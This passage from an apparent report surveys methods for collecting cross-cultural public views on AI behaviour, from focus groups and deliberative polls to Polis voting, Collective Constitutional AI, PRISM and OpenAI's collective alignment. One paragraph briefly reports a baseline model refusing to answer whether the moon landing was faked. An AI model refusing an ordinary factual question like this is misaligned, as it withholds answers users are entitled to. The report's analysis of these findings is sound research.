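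Google DeepMind's *STELA* project (Bergman, Marchal and colleagues, 2024) held eight online focus groups with 44 people from four communities in the United States: female, Latino, African American and Southeast Asian. Before their session, participants rated six to nine example chatbot conversations from "not appropriate" to "fully appropriate" and explained their ratings. They then discussed the conversations for 90 minutes and anonymously rated each one again.

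In one conversation, the chatbot said there were few African Americans in technology because of unequal access to computers. A participant called this "partly correct" but said it ignored the worse services that states provide to Black schools. The answer might still have scored well on a question about accuracy, despite the omission that bothered her.

The researchers turned participants' comments into 38 rules and compared them with rules that developers had published for three chatbots by 2023. Impartiality made up 21 percent of the community rules, 4 percent of the rules for DeepMind's Sparrow, and none of the rules for Claude or Llama 2. The developers put far more weight on avoiding harm. The community rules contained nothing on human rights such as privacy. This doesn't show that participants cared little about privacy, because the researchers had chosen conversations about insulting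 or biased speech, where privacy was unlikely to come up.

Concrete cases help participants say what they mean, but whoever writes the cases limits what participants can talk about. Bergman and colleagues partly corrected for this by asking the first group from each community what was missing and adding its answers to the second group's cases. They acknowledge that participants neither wrote the rules nor used the chatbot.

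Abstract principles are more useful for checking what a discussion has missed. After an hour on real cases, a facilitator can show participants a list such as Jobin and colleagues' eleven principles and ask which ones they haven't mentioned and whether that matters. Participants can then test a rule they have agreed on against a new case. For example, the case of an unconscious patient may make them reconsider the rule "Never share a diagnosis without permission."

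Professionals also need questions they can answer from experience. ADAPT Centre's *KT4D hosts successful first workshop on Re-Imagining Ethical AI* (2023) describes a session in Dublin for software developers and people who oversee or fund their work. KT4D, a European project on technology and democracy, planned three workshops with this group. Participants discussed the ethical problems in their work, the tools they relied on, and how well prepared they felt to consider the cultures of their users. They then redesigned the process of ethical software development. Developers can say whether they feel prepared, but they would only be guessing if asked what users in another country want. The announcement gives no participant numbers or findings, so the session can serve as a model agenda but not as evidence of what developers think.

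### Which groups and harms to ask about

A team can choose good cases only if it knows who might be harmed and how. For *Re-imagining Algorithmic Fairness in India and Beyond*, Sambasivan, Arnesen and colleagues (2021) interviewed 36 researchers, activists and lawyers, each with 10 to 30 years' experience of working with marginalised Indian communities or on social justice. They also studied Indian AI projects, policy documents and news reports. Most research on fair algorithms examined race and gender, the categories that dominate American debate. Caste and religion also matter in India, and they need different tests.

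Suppose a lender's AI approves 60 percent of applications from Dalits, who face severe caste discrimination, and 85 percent from everyone else. If Dalits make up a fifth of both male and female applicants, the AI approves 80 percent of each group, so an audit by gender would not reveal the disparity.

The interviews also gave reasons to doubt that data describe people reliably. Half of Indians had no internet access at the time, so the models fitted people with rich digital records, typically middle-class men. A test that demands identical treatment could also classify India's reserved places for disadvantaged groups as bias. In the United States, researchers, journalists and campaigners had exposed failures in facial recognition and brought about bans in some places, but Sambasivan and colleagues found far fewer people and institutions able to do this in India. They warned that making a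 model's outputs fairer could be "window dressing" if the people it harmed had no way to challenge it.

These were expert interviews in English, not workshops with Dalits or people without internet access. A team can use them to decide whom to invite and which harms to include in its cases, but not to learn how those people would rank the harms. Later projects have tried to combine expert and community knowledge. *Building Benchmarks from the Ground Up* (2025) describes tests for health chatbots in which community members supply data and work with experts to decide what counts as a good answer.

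### Groups and facilitators

Separate groups let people use their own language and shared experience. A Southeast Asian participant in STELA didn't have to explain a stereotype to people who had never encountered it. The organisers kept each group varied in age, income and region, which made it harder to mistake one kind of member for the whole community. The German and Japanese groups were also separate. This made local facilitation easier, but nobody had to negotiate with someone from the other country.

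In mixed groups, people can challenge each other directly. But interpretation slows the discussion, and if everyone has to speak English, the most fluent speakers will probably say the most. A team can combine some advantages of mixed and separate groups by having the groups work apart first and then exchange results. In *Imagining AI and a Prospective Metaverse*, for example, Hohendanner describes using the Japanese stories to start discussions in Germany.

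Local facilitators are more likely to recognise a polite refusal, but they may belong to the same hierarchy as the participants. For example, a nurse may not criticise her hospital in front of a doctor who works there. An outsider can ask naive questions and may be safer to complain to, but is more likely to miss hints. A local facilitator could lead the session while an outside colleague observes, and they could compare notes afterwards. In STELA, a professional American moderator who understood language models ran the sessions while a researcher listened off screen.

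### Coding answers in different languages

Analysts compare discussions by attaching labels such as "privacy" or "loss of control" to what people said or wrote. Chen and colleagues had the German and Japanese notes translated into English, and bilingual researchers checked the translations. One person labelled all 217 notes. A second labelled a sample without knowing which country each note came from, so that national stereotypes were less likely to influence the labels.

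They measured agreement between the two with Cohen's kappa, which allows for agreement by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two analysts each label 10 of 100 notes "privacy". They agree on 90 notes overall, but both apply the label to only five. By chance they would agree on 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.82 of the notes, so kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.44. Complete agreement would give 1. In the German-Japanese study, kappa was 0.93 for descriptions of conflicts but 0.56 for fears, so the researchers used fears only as supporting evidence.

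A high kappa doesn't show that the translation is right, because two people can agree on how to label a mistranslated note. Japanese speakers often leave out the subject of a sentence, for example, and a translator working into English has to supply one. If the translator writes "the team was ignored" where the speaker meant herself, Japanese participants will look more group-minded than they are. Native speakers can check for this by labelling some of the original notes.

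In the study by Arzberger and colleagues, two researchers sorted the material separately and then discussed their interpretations instead of calculating kappa, because they held that a value can reasonably be interpreted in several ways. For the metaverse workshop, three researchers who grew up in Japan and two who grew up in Germany analysed the stories together. Discussion suits research into what stories mean, but a study that reports how often participants in each country mentioned something also needs a measure of agreement such as kappa.

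### How workshops go wrong

Participants may agree out of politeness. One sign is a quick, unanimous yes with no questions or examples. STELA's anonymous second rating is a better check. If all six members of a group say that a hospital's assistant may message relatives first, but four privately rate this 2 out of 7, the facilitator shouldn't report a consensus. She could ask whom the rule might hurt, which lets people raise an objection without presenting it as their own. Private ratings can also change because someone heard a good argument, so she needs to ask for reasons too.

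Senior people may speak for everyone. In one of Hu and colleagues' families, an uncle forbade disclosure. If he came to a workshop with his relatives, the group would probably report his view as the family's. Typical signs are others waiting for one person to speak, repeating his words or dropping their own ideas once he has spoken. Facilitators can have everyone write down an answer before the discussion, then invite junior members to speak first. For the metaverse workshop, Hohendanner and colleagues spread occupations across groups and limited the age range within each group, to weaken the hierarchies participants knew from work.

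Some concerns disappear during a workshop without anyone rejecting them. *Negotiating Future Visions with AI-Generated Images in Cooperative Design Workshops* (Kubota, Maruya and colleagues, 2026) studied 31 people at a science museum in Japan who imagined future cities in eight groups. Facilitators turned each round of discussion into an AI-generated image, which the group then discussed and revised. The images drew attention to how the city looked and away from who would use it and what infrastructure it would need. They also made some participants' ideas more central than others'. Groups didn't always notice these shifts. A facilitator can list every concern from the first round and read the list out before the final presentation, so that the group decides what to drop.

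A scenario may make sense in only one country. German participants given a scenario about a loan app that phones a borrower's contacts about her debt may spend the session asking whether this is legal. A scenario about a missing credit report may mean little to a Kenyan trader who has only ever borrowed by phone. Facilitators can spot a mismatch when participants question the setting and never reach the dilemma. Local partners can write a version for each country that keeps the same problem, in which a lender judges someone by information that another person supplied. A few cognitive interviews in each country can then show whether people see the same problem in both versions.

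Finally, researchers may present a small sample as representative of a whole country. Chen and colleagues warn against this, but they write in their summary that Germans more often imagined an AI in the background and that Japanese participants imagined an embodied one. Their table of the ten characters doesn't show this difference, since half of the AIs in each group are visible (two of the four German ones and three of the six Japanese ones). The characters differed more in their roles. Three of the four German ones were mediators or supporters, while four of the six Japanese ones were tools or analysts.

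Chance alone easily produces gaps of this kind. Suppose each group in both countries had a 50 percent chance of including some feature. With four groups in one country and six in the other, the shares that included it would differ by 25 percentage points or more in 53 percent of studies. Running more groups would reduce this problem, but not the difference in who took part. The German participants were mostly students, with an average age of 25, and the Japanese participants were mostly mid-career professionals, with an average age of nearly 40. In either country, someone who has managed a team for years may want different help with a quarrel than a student does.

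## Comparing public deliberations held in several countries

A workshop can show why people disagree, but it is too small to measure how common each view is in a country. A survey can measure this, but it records what people think before they have heard any arguments. In a deliberative poll, researchers survey a representative sample, give its members information and time to discuss it, and then survey them again. The political scientist James Fishkin developed the method in the 1980s. *DeliberationBench* (2026) summarises his findings that participants often change their minds and learn facts, and that discussion can reduce polarisation on complex policy questions, as opposed to symbolic issues tied to identity.

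Fishkin's Deliberative Democracy Lab at Stanford University has run two such polls on generative AI with Meta. The first, in October 2023, covered Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States. The second, a year later, covered India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa and Turkey.

### How a deliberative poll works

Chang, Ciesla and colleagues (2024), in *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis*, describe the 2023 forum, which had six steps.

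1. **Survey a sample.** The polling company YouGov surveyed about 16,300 adults and asked whether they would join an online discussion. A third said yes.
2. **Set aside a control group.** The organisers invited 3,974 of these volunteers to the event and assigned the other 1,502 to a control group, which would only answer surveys.
3. **Brief the participants.** Participants received background material with arguments for and against 38 proposals, such as letting chatbots remember past conversations. An advisory committee checked the material.
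4. **Discuss in small groups.** The 1,545 people who took part met by video over a weekend, in their own language and only with people from their own country. Software managed the speaking queue, prompted quiet members and stepped in if anyone was uncivil.
5. **Question experts.** Each group drafted questions, and experts with competing views answered a selection in sessions for everyone.
6. **Survey everyone again.** Participants and 1,108 members of the control group answered the same questions as before.

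*Beyond Polarization* (2026), which analyses several of the lab's events, adds that organisers pay participants and assign them to small groups at random.

The control group shows how far opinions would have moved without the event:

effect of discussion = change among participants − change in the control group

One proposal would let chatbots use past conversations without telling the user. On a scale from 0 (strongly oppose) to 10 (strongly support), Brazilian participants' average rating fell from 5.08 to 4.02 after deliberation. The average in the Brazilian control group, which did not deliberate, rose by only 0.09, so the effect of deliberation was −1.15. American participants' average rating fell by 0.97 and their control group's fell by 0.37, so the effect was −0.60. The American control group's rating may have fallen because the first survey made people think about the issue.

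Chang and colleagues calculated 144 such effects, for 36 proposals in four countries. Thirty were statistically significant, and about seven would be expected to be significant by chance. Discussion changed some opinions, but in most cases any effect was too small to detect. The researchers point out that unchanged opinions are also informative, because people kept them after hearing the counterarguments.

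The control group is an imperfect match for the participants. Only 39 percent of the people invited to the event took part, while 74 percent of the control group answered the second survey, so the participants may have been more motivated. In Germany, the two groups already differed significantly on 13 of the 36 proposals before the event.

### What people in four countries wanted from chatbots

The table shows the percentage of participants in favour of each proposal before and after the discussions.

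| Proposal | Brazil | Germany | Spain | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use past conversations without telling the user | 42 → 30 | 34 → 25 | 45 → 38 | 44 → 34 |
| Use past conversations if the user knows and can delete them | 77 → 83 | 78 → 81 | 75 → 88 | 67 → 78 |
| Be as humanlike as possible without telling the user | 27 → 24 | 17 → 15 | 18 → 19 | 23 → 19 |
| Offer friendly companionship only, not romance | 73 → 78 | 78 → 78 | 70 → 77 | 68 → 73 |
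| Use data such as online activity to personalise answers | 70 → 65 | 33 → 32 | 57 → 59 | 47 → 43 |
| Use such data with the user's permission | 84 → 83 | 59 → 58 | 72 → 80 | 68 → 71 |
| Be humanlike | 48 → 48 | 42 → 40 | 38 → 54 | 39 → 43 |

Participants in all four countries wanted to know what a chatbot was doing and to have some control over it. They differed most on the use of online activity, which twice as many Brazilians as Germans supported. Asking permission first raised German support from 32 to 58 percent, so many Germans seem to object to the lack of consent more than to the use of the data. A developer would have majority support in all four countries if it asked permission, but only in Brazil and Spain if it didn't.

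After the discussions, between 61 and 70 percent of participants in each country wanted chatbots to draw on the perspectives of the user's national organisations, unless those perspectives conflicted with human rights or marginalised some groups. Without that condition, support was between 30 and 44 percent. Before the discussions, 54 percent of Brazilian participants had supported the unconditional version.

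Some of the differences may come from how people answer questionnaires. Before the discussions, Brazil had the highest average rating on 24 of 35 proposals, including some that are hard to reconcile. Afterwards, 65 percent of Brazilians wanted chatbots to use online activity to personalise answers, and 61 percent wanted them to prioritise standard answers that don't rely on it, so at least 26 percent supported both. These people may have wanted standard answers with some personalisation, or tended to agree with proposals in general.

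Ambiguous wording could also have affected the results. In Brazil, 77 percent wanted chatbots to draw perspectives "from the country in which they were created", compared with 48 percent in Spain. "They" could refer to the chatbots or the perspectives. Brazilians who took it to mean the chatbots were probably endorsing American views, while those who took it to mean the perspectives were endorsing local ones.

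Differences within countries were often larger than those between them. Before the event, Americans under 45 supported three proposals 20 to 40 points more than older Americans did: romantic chatbots, using chatbots for any legal purpose, and getting help from chatbots with human relationships. The four countries differed by at most 19 points on these proposals. German men were about 20 points more willing than German women to let chatbots say things that some people find offensive, and discussion hardly changed this gap.

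### Whether discussion brought the countries closer

Meta's *Leading the Way in Governance Innovation With Community Forums on AI* (2024) reports that participants' perspectives changed "by as much as 20.5%" on some questions, "and often toward consensus". That figure matches the rise in the share of German participants who knew what it means for a chatbot to "hallucinate". The largest change in support for any proposal was 16 points, in Spain, where participants went from being the least in favour of humanlike chatbots of any country to the most in favour.

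Chang and colleagues give each country's average ratings for 35 proposals, scored from 0 to 10. Among participants, the gap between the highest and lowest country averages narrowed on 23 proposals after the event and widened on 12, and the average gap fell from 1.15 to 0.99 points. In the control group, the average gap rose slightly, from 0.89 to 0.94, so discussion may have brought the countries closer by about 0.2 points. But the participants' countries had started further apart, and after a weekend of discussion they were still no closer together than the countries in the control group.

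Public opinion in different countries can also move in the same direction without converging. Support for secretly using past conversations fell in all four countries, but the gap between Spain and Germany, the most and least supportive, grew from 11 to 13 points.

Whether deliberation brings countries closer together also depends on the measure. Participants chose how often a chatbot should tell users that it is a bot. Before the event, Americans most often wanted a reminder with every answer, while people in the other three countries preferred a single notice at registration. Afterwards, the countries' top choices converged, with a single notice the most popular everywhere. But support for a reminder with every answer fell to 6 percent in Spain and stayed at 27 percent in Brazil, widening the gap between countries from 14 to 21 points.

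Part of the movement also comes from fewer people answering "don't know", rather than from people changing their minds. The share of Americans who thought that a chatbot with an entertaining personality should stick to that role rose from 43 to 58 percent, while "don't know" fell from 24 to 13 percent. Among those with an opinion, support rose from 56 to 67 percent, a smaller rise.

Each country deliberated separately, so Germans and Brazilians never had to answer each other's objections. Any convergence came from the briefings, the experts and the arguments that people in each country happened to share. If the briefings had left out a concern common in one country, participants elsewhere would probably not have heard of it.

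### Five countries on AI agents

The 2024 forum asked how AI agents, which carry out tasks for their users, should behave. According to Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (2025), nearly 900 people took part and 1,033 formed the control group. Participants in each country again deliberated separately, in English, Hindi, Turkish or Arabic. This choice of languages left out many people in India, Nigeria and South Africa, particularly those with less schooling.

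*Deliberative Democracy and the Ethical Challenges of Generative AI*, a summary by CDDRL, the Stanford centre that houses the lab, describes 19 proposals. Participants preferred to choose what an agent remembers rather than have it remember by default. They wanted it to be open about the tasks it completes and to say when it is picking up on their emotions. They were more willing to let agents help with relationships if the other person knew. These preferences resemble those in the 2023 forum, although the proposals differed.

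Tsoi reports in *Comparing African Voices on AI* that after discussion, 82.8 percent of Nigerians but only 58.1 percent of South Africans supported agents that remember past behaviour by default. With roughly 180 participants per country, the margin of error on this 25-point gap is about 9 points, so chance is an unlikely explanation. A more plausible one is that Nigerian participants tended to agree with whatever was proposed, since 90.9 percent also supported letting users choose what an agent remembers, and 88.5 percent supported agents that respond to emotional cues if the user knows. Because more than four in five Nigerians supported each of the two memory options, the eight-point difference between them is better evidence of their preferences than either figure alone.

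Serban's *Deliberating AI in India* reports that discussion in India had its largest effect on support for letting users select and update what an agent remembers, raising it by 17.9 percent. Yadav's *Public Attitudes Toward AI in Saudi Arabia* and Hernandez Marquez's *Exploring AI Perceptions in Turkey* report that support for agents that help with relationships without the other person's knowledge fell in Saudi Arabia and fell slightly in Turkey.

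An average over all five countries can hide differences within each country. According to CDDRL's summary, gender had no significant or consistent influence on ratings. Serban also found no gender difference in India, but Yadav and Hernandez Marquez found that men in Saudi Arabia and Turkey were generally more supportive than women, for example of personalisation.

A later forum directly addressed adapting AI to cultures. According to *People Shaping AI*, Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab brought together 503 people from India and the United States in November 2025, this time with six companies, including Microsoft and PayPal. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* reports that participants in both countries preferred agents tailored to their culture over standardised ones, but wanted agents to ask users about their preferences instead of inferring them from location or language.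 A hospital that followed this advice would ask each patient on admission who should hear the results first, instead of giving its AI assistant a German setting and a Chinese setting.

### Meta's role and the people who took part

Meta sponsored both forums and chose the four countries for the first, all of which have many Meta users. Its commercial interests don't make the answers wrong, and the advisory committee and control group are real safeguards. But the sponsor's questions limit what a forum can find. The 12 topics in 2023 all concerned how chatbots should behave, not who should own, regulate or profit from them.

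A sponsor can also choose which results to emphasise. Meta's *Our 2024 Community Forum on Generative AI* concludes that the public in the five countries "supports a vision for personalized AI", within limits. CDDRL's summary begins with transparency, consent, security and privacy. Both are consistent with the results, since participants supported personalisation with controls, but a product manager who read only Meta's might think the controls were a minor point.

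The samples may also be less representative than Chang and colleagues suggest. They write that their results are generalisable to each country's population because they weighted participants by age, gender and education. But only 9.4 percent of the people in the first survey took part, and this weighting can't correct for any greater interest in AI among people willing to discuss it for a weekend. About 60 percent of participants had used ChatGPT or a similar chatbot, less than a year after ChatGPT came out.

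### Voting on other people's statements

Participants in a deliberative poll consider proposals written by others, while online platforms such as Polis and Remesh let them submit their own statements. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) describes the first approach as gathering reflective opinions on "constrained options" and the second as gathering them on "open-ended questions".

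On Polis, people write short statements and vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on statements by others. They can't reply to each other, so arguments don't escalate, but nobody can ask what a statement means. On Remesh, a moderator puts an open question to everyone at once. Participants type an answer and vote on a sample of other people's answers, and the software uses these votes to estimate how they would have voted on the answers they didn't see.

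With hundreds of statements, organisers need a way to find those with broad support. Polis first sorts people who vote alike into opinion groups. It then calculates a group-aware consensus score, which is high only if every group tends to agree. For each group, it calculates:

group score = (1 + agree votes) / (2 + all votes)

It then multiplies the group scores together. The added 1 and 2 keep a statement from ranking at the top on very few votes. A statement whose only vote in a group is in favour scores 2/3 in that group, not 1.

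Suppose 1,000 people vote and fall into one group of 800 and another of 200.

| Statement | Agreement in group of 800 | Agreement in group of 200 | Overall support | Consensus score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 10% | 74% | 0.09 |
| B | 65% | 65% | 65% | 0.42 |

For statement A, the group scores are 721/802 (about 0.90) and 21/202 (about 0.10), and their product is 0.09. A majority vote would favour A, but B has the higher consensus score because the large group can't outvote the small one. Developers have also used Polis results to train a language model.

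The scores are hard to compare between countries because they shrink as the number of groups grows. A statement with 65 percent support in every group scores 0.42 with two groups but only 0.18 with four. If German voters formed two groups and Japanese voters four, the statement would look far more divisive in Japan. Analysts can correct for this by taking the nth root of the score, where n is the number of groups, which gives 0.65 in both cases.

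A more serious problem for research on cultures is that the groups come from voting patterns, so a cultural minority may not appear as a group. Suppose 1,000 people, 40 of whom speak a minority language, vote on rules for a hospital's AI assistant. Their votes on most statements divide them over privacy into two groups of 500, with 20 minority speakers in each. One statement proposes that the assistant use only the national language. Of the 960 majority speakers, 768 (80 percent) agree, but only two of the 40 minority speakers do.

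In each privacy group, 385 of 500 people agree, so the consensus score is high, at 0.59. If the software had treated minority speakers as one group and everyone else as another, the score would have been 0.06. The hospital could therefore adopt the rule as a point of consensus even though nearly everyone it would harm had voted against it. To avoid this, organisers can ask participants about their language, religion or other relevant background and calculate the score for those groups as well.

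### The Global Dialogues

The Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit organisation, uses online voting in more countries. Its *2025 Global Dialogues Index* covers seven rounds of questions about AI with more than 6,000 people in 70 countries. Participants answer survey questions, explain some of their answers in their own words, and vote on other people's explanations. They don't receive a weekend of briefings and discussion, so the results are closer to those of a survey that asks for reasons than to those of a deliberative poll.

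In the 2025 rounds, 58 percent of participants trusted AI chatbots more than their elected representatives. But in the sixth round, only 38 percent agreed that AI could make better decisions on their behalf than their representatives, according to the Collective Intelligence Project's *When AI Acts For You (Or As You)*. About eight in ten preferred an AI that asks permission before acting in high-stakes settings, even if this makes it slower.

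Two further rounds show how thinly each one covers the world. The eighth had 1,041 participants in 64 countries, and the ninth had 1,103 in 69, as the Collective Intelligence Project reports. A round with about 1,000 people in 70 countries has roughly 15 people per country. If half of them agree with a statement, the margin of error is:

1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / 15) = 0.25, or 25 percentage points

If a deliberation has about 15 participants from a country and half of them agree with a statement, the share of that country's population who agree could be anywhere from 25 to 75 percent. The margin of error for the difference between two such countries is about 36 points. Reducing the margin to 5 points per country would take about 385 participants in each, or some 27,000 across 70 countries.

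Picking out the most extreme results makes the problem worse. Suppose exactly half the population of each of 64 countries agrees with a statement, and a survey asks 16 people in each. By chance alone, the lowest country would typically show about 20 percent agreement and the highest about 80 percent. The Collective Intelligence Project's *Built on Shared Knowledge*, which covers the eighth round, highlights, for example, that 10 percent of Buddhists but 75 percent of participants in Indonesia agreed that a guaranteed income would breed laziness and corruption. The difference may be real, but the comparison is between a religion and a country, and a few people's answers could have shifted either figure considerably.

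Comparing regions is safer than comparing countries because each region has more participants. Even so, the eighth round's analysis treats North America as an exception because its participants were almost evenly split between a society with guaranteed jobs (47 percent) and one with a guaranteed income (41 percent), while participants overall preferred jobs by 52 percent to 39 percent. If 200 of the participants were North American, the margin of error on their 6-point lead for jobs would be about 13 points, so their preferences might match everyone else's.

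Larger samples would solve only part of the problem. The 2025 index describes each round's participants as "a representative sample of the globe", but the Collective Intelligence Project's account of the eighth round says that round was not a nationally representative poll. The organisers recruited participants through Prolific, an online research panel, and 67 percent were under 35. Recruiting 27,000 people this way would give a precise estimate of what young, urban internet users in each country think, but could still miss the views of most other people there.

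## Using people's answers to set how a language model behaves

After collecting people's views, a developer can write them up as rules for a language model to learn from, or have people choose between the model's responses and train the model on those choices. Both methods tend to lose information about where people disagreed.

### From public statements to training principles

In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project let members of the public write the rules for a language model. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao et al., 2024) describes how 1,002 American adults proposed rules on Polis and voted on each other's proposals. The sample was representative in age, gender, income and region, but the researchers excluded people who had never read about or discussed generative AI. Participants had to vote on 30 statements before adding their own. They submitted 1,127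 statements and cast 38,252 votes.

The researchers turned these statements into a "constitution", a list of principles for training a model, in five steps.

1. **Moderate.** They removed duplicate, offensive, unclear and irrelevant statements, which left 275.
2. **Select.** They took the statements with the highest group-aware consensus until they had 95 distinct ideas, the same number as in the constitution Anthropic had written for its Claude models. With two opinion groups, the cut-off meant roughly 85 percent agreement in each.
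3. **Merge.** They combined similar statements so that no idea counted twice.
4. **Reword.** They turned each statement into an instruction for comparing responses. "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful".
5. **Train.** A model compared pairs of responses using these principles, and training made the preferred kind of response more likely.

Each step involved judgement. Moderators removed "The AI should report illegal activity", for example, because a constitution only affects how a model responds and can't give it a way to contact the police. The selection step also favoured uncontroversial ideas. A statement with 95 percent support in one group and 60 percent in the other would not have been selected. On many divisive questions, the model's behaviour therefore depended on the rest of its training.

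Huang and colleagues tested the effect by training a second model in the same way on Anthropic's constitution. The two constitutions shared about half of their ideas. The public put more emphasis on objectivity, impartiality and accessibility for disabled people, and more often described what the AI should do than what it should avoid. The two models scored within half a point of each other on tests of language and mathematics. The public model showed less bias on all nine dimensions of a test that measures whether a model relies on stereotypes when a question gives too little information to answer it.

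Human raters found the models about equally helpful. On harm, the standard model scored 22 points higher on a chess-style rating, which corresponds to winning about 53 of 100 comparisons. Huang and colleagues call this score "harmlessness" in the text but "harmfulness" in their table, so it is unclear which model was less harmful.

The models also behaved differently on controversial topics. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, the public model explained the evidence that it was real, while the standard model refused to answer. But the public model more often declined to give political opinions. None of these tests directly measured how well either model followed its constitution. The principles also came only from Americans.

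### What people choose and what they say they want

Most developers rely heavily on reinforcement learning from human feedback. People choose between AI responses, and their choices form a preference dataset. Developers use this dataset to train software that scores responses, then train the language model to produce high-scoring responses more often.

*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) contains 8,011 conversations between 1,500 people from 75 countries and 21 language models. Participants picked their own topics, often controversial ones. Up to four models answered each opening message, and the participant rated every response on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The dataset links each rating to a profile of the person who gave it, so researchers can check who disagrees with whom.

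Even the most popular model in the American sample had only a 45 percent chance of being someone's first choice when it appeared alongside three random others, compared with 25 percent by chance. Rankings also varied by region. One small model from the French company Mistral ranked seven places higher among participants in Africa than overall, and one of Meta's Llama models ranked seven places lower in Asia. Some of these regional differences may be due to chance, since rankings based on 100 people were unstable.

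Before the conversations, participants wrote instructions for an ideal AI in their own words. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026), in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, sorted all 1,500 answers by the values they mentioned. Truthfulness appeared in 49 percent of answers, and no other value appeared in more than 23 percent. People meant different things by truth. Some wanted expert consensus, some wanted every side of an argument, and others wanted facts that were unpopular or politically incorrect. A model that satisfies the first group by citing medical authorities may seem evasive to people who want unpopular facts.

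Other wishes conflicted. Of the 15 percent who mentioned human-like behaviour, 57 percent wanted it and 33 percent rejected it. Of the 11 percent who mentioned restrictions on what AI may say, 65 percent were in favour and 23 percent against. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale found some regional differences, such as more requests for customisation from Nordic participants, but they had no prior hypotheses and treat these results as exploratory. Two people who coded the same answers agreed only moderately (kappa 0.49), so small differences between values mean little.

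Many people also attached conditions to their instructions. One wrote that an AI "should never sound human, unless otherwise asked". A choice between two responses can't record this condition, because the person would sometimes choose the formal response and sometimes the chatty one, and the dataset would show only that their choices were inconsistent.

Choices can even contradict what people say they value. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale checked 50 conversations and found 12 responses that made factual claims. Nine of those responses contained at least one error, and in two cases the user had picked the response with the most mistakes. A model trained on such choices could become less truthful, even though people asked for truthfulness more than any other quality.

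### Responses that people never see

People can only choose from the responses in front of them. Suppose a religious user writes that she is struggling with a loss. She might want the model to mention her faith, but if all four responses are secular, she has to pick the one she dislikes least. If that is the shortest one, the dataset records a preference for short secular responses.

*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026), a study by researchers at Meta, tested how often this happens. It surveyed a total of 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 of 60 everyday prompts, such as requests for travel advice or help with writing, and chose between four responses to each in their own language. Three were written to differ in values, and for most prompts these lay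 along one of Inglehart and Welzel's two dimensions, with one at each end and one in the middle. The fourth was an ordinary response from a Llama model.

The researchers scored each person on two dimensions, one running from 0 (traditional values) to 1 (secular-rational values) and the other from 0 (survival values) to 1 (self-expression values). In every country, the average was near the middle and individuals varied widely. The researchers collected responses to the same prompts from 21 language models and had another model score the responses. In English, all 21 leaned towards secular and self-expression values, and their scores matched those of only 41 percent of people.

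Zhang and colleagues calculated this figure by taking the lowest model score on each dimension and counting the people who scored at least that high on both. It is not the share of choices that a model would get right. The other 59 percent of people were more traditional, or more concerned with security, than any of the models. The models leaned the same way, but less strongly, in French, Italian and Portuguese, and some gave more traditional responses in Hindi.

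The variation among people is partly noise, because each score depends on few choices. If the prompts were split evenly between the two dimensions, each person saw about seven prompts on each. Someone who picked at random among the three written responses would score between 0.2 and 0.8 about 95 percent of the time. The noise makes the 41 percent figure less certain, but it can't explain why every model leaned in the same direction.

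Developers usually create a set of responses by running a model several times with some randomness, which changes the wording more than the values. On average, only 15 percent of sets of four responses made this way included one that expressed traditional values, and 30 percent included one that expressed survival values. When Zhang and colleagues instead asked a model to write four responses at once that "represent diverse values", these shares rose to 60 and 53 percent. People with traditional values could therefore choose a response that expressed them more often.

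They then tested whether a model could learn the missing values. An AI judge chose the response closest to a given value from each set in PRISM, and the researchers trained models on its choices. When the judge chose among the original responses, which came from 21 different models, the trained models expressed the value hardly more than before. When it chose among deliberately varied responses from a single model, the trained models beat the untrained version in about 70 to 90 percent of comparisons. The experiment shows what models can learn from a dataset, but because an AI made the choices in place of people, it doesn't show whether users would like the result.

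Two-fifths of the new sets still had no traditional response. The method also depends on how the model interprets diverse values. If asked for four views on marriage in India, a model might vary how religious the views are and never mention caste. Participants in a co-creation workshop could supply responses that the model doesn't generate.

Zhang and colleagues used the method to build Community Alignment, a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the same five countries. Two-thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English. For each of 2,582 prompts, at least ten people judged the same responses, so researchers can see where they disagree. In PRISM, only one person judged the responses to each prompt.

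### Changing OpenAI's rules

OpenAI's Model Spec is a public document that sets out how its models should behave. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes an attempt to revise it with public input. About 1,000 people in 19 countries took part, a third of them in the United States. Each person ranked four possible responses to each of 5 to 20 prompts and explained the rankings. Participants had to be able to read English but could write their explanations in their own language.

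OpenAI then had one of its models, GPT-5 Thinking, rank the same responses by applying the Model Spec. People agreed with the model's rankings about 80 percent of the time. If agreement was counted over pairs of responses, ranking at random would have produced 50 percent. Agreement was high on honesty, fairness and objectivity. Disagreements were mostly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

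The 80 percent figure doesn't directly measure support for the rules. Participants never read the Model Spec, and OpenAI had already trained the ranking model on data about human preferences. Its rankings may have matched people's partly because of that training, especially where the rules are vague.

Researchers and a reasoning model each turned the disagreements into proposed changes, which OpenAI's staff then reviewed. OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), a summary by an AI vendor, gives the wording of one adopted change. The old rule allowed "general persuasive political content" that didn't exploit the characteristics of an individual or group. The new rule allows political content for "an unspecified or broad audience", whatever the topic, party or politician.

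The change OpenAI adopted clarified an existing permission, but it did not adopt two proposals that would have allowed the model to do more. Many participants wanted the model to write political content tailored to particular audiences, but OpenAI considered the risk of mass individual targeting too high. Many also supported erotica for consenting adults, which OpenAI agreed to in principle but postponed until it had better safeguards. LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025) gives the same account and adds that participants may not have considered such risks in a brief ranking task.

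The exercise was also unlikely to find cultural differences, because OpenAI looked for preferences that participants shared. OpenAI acknowledges that on some questions no single default will satisfy everyone. It didn't ask participants whether the final proposals reflected what they had meant.

### Criteria written by the crowd

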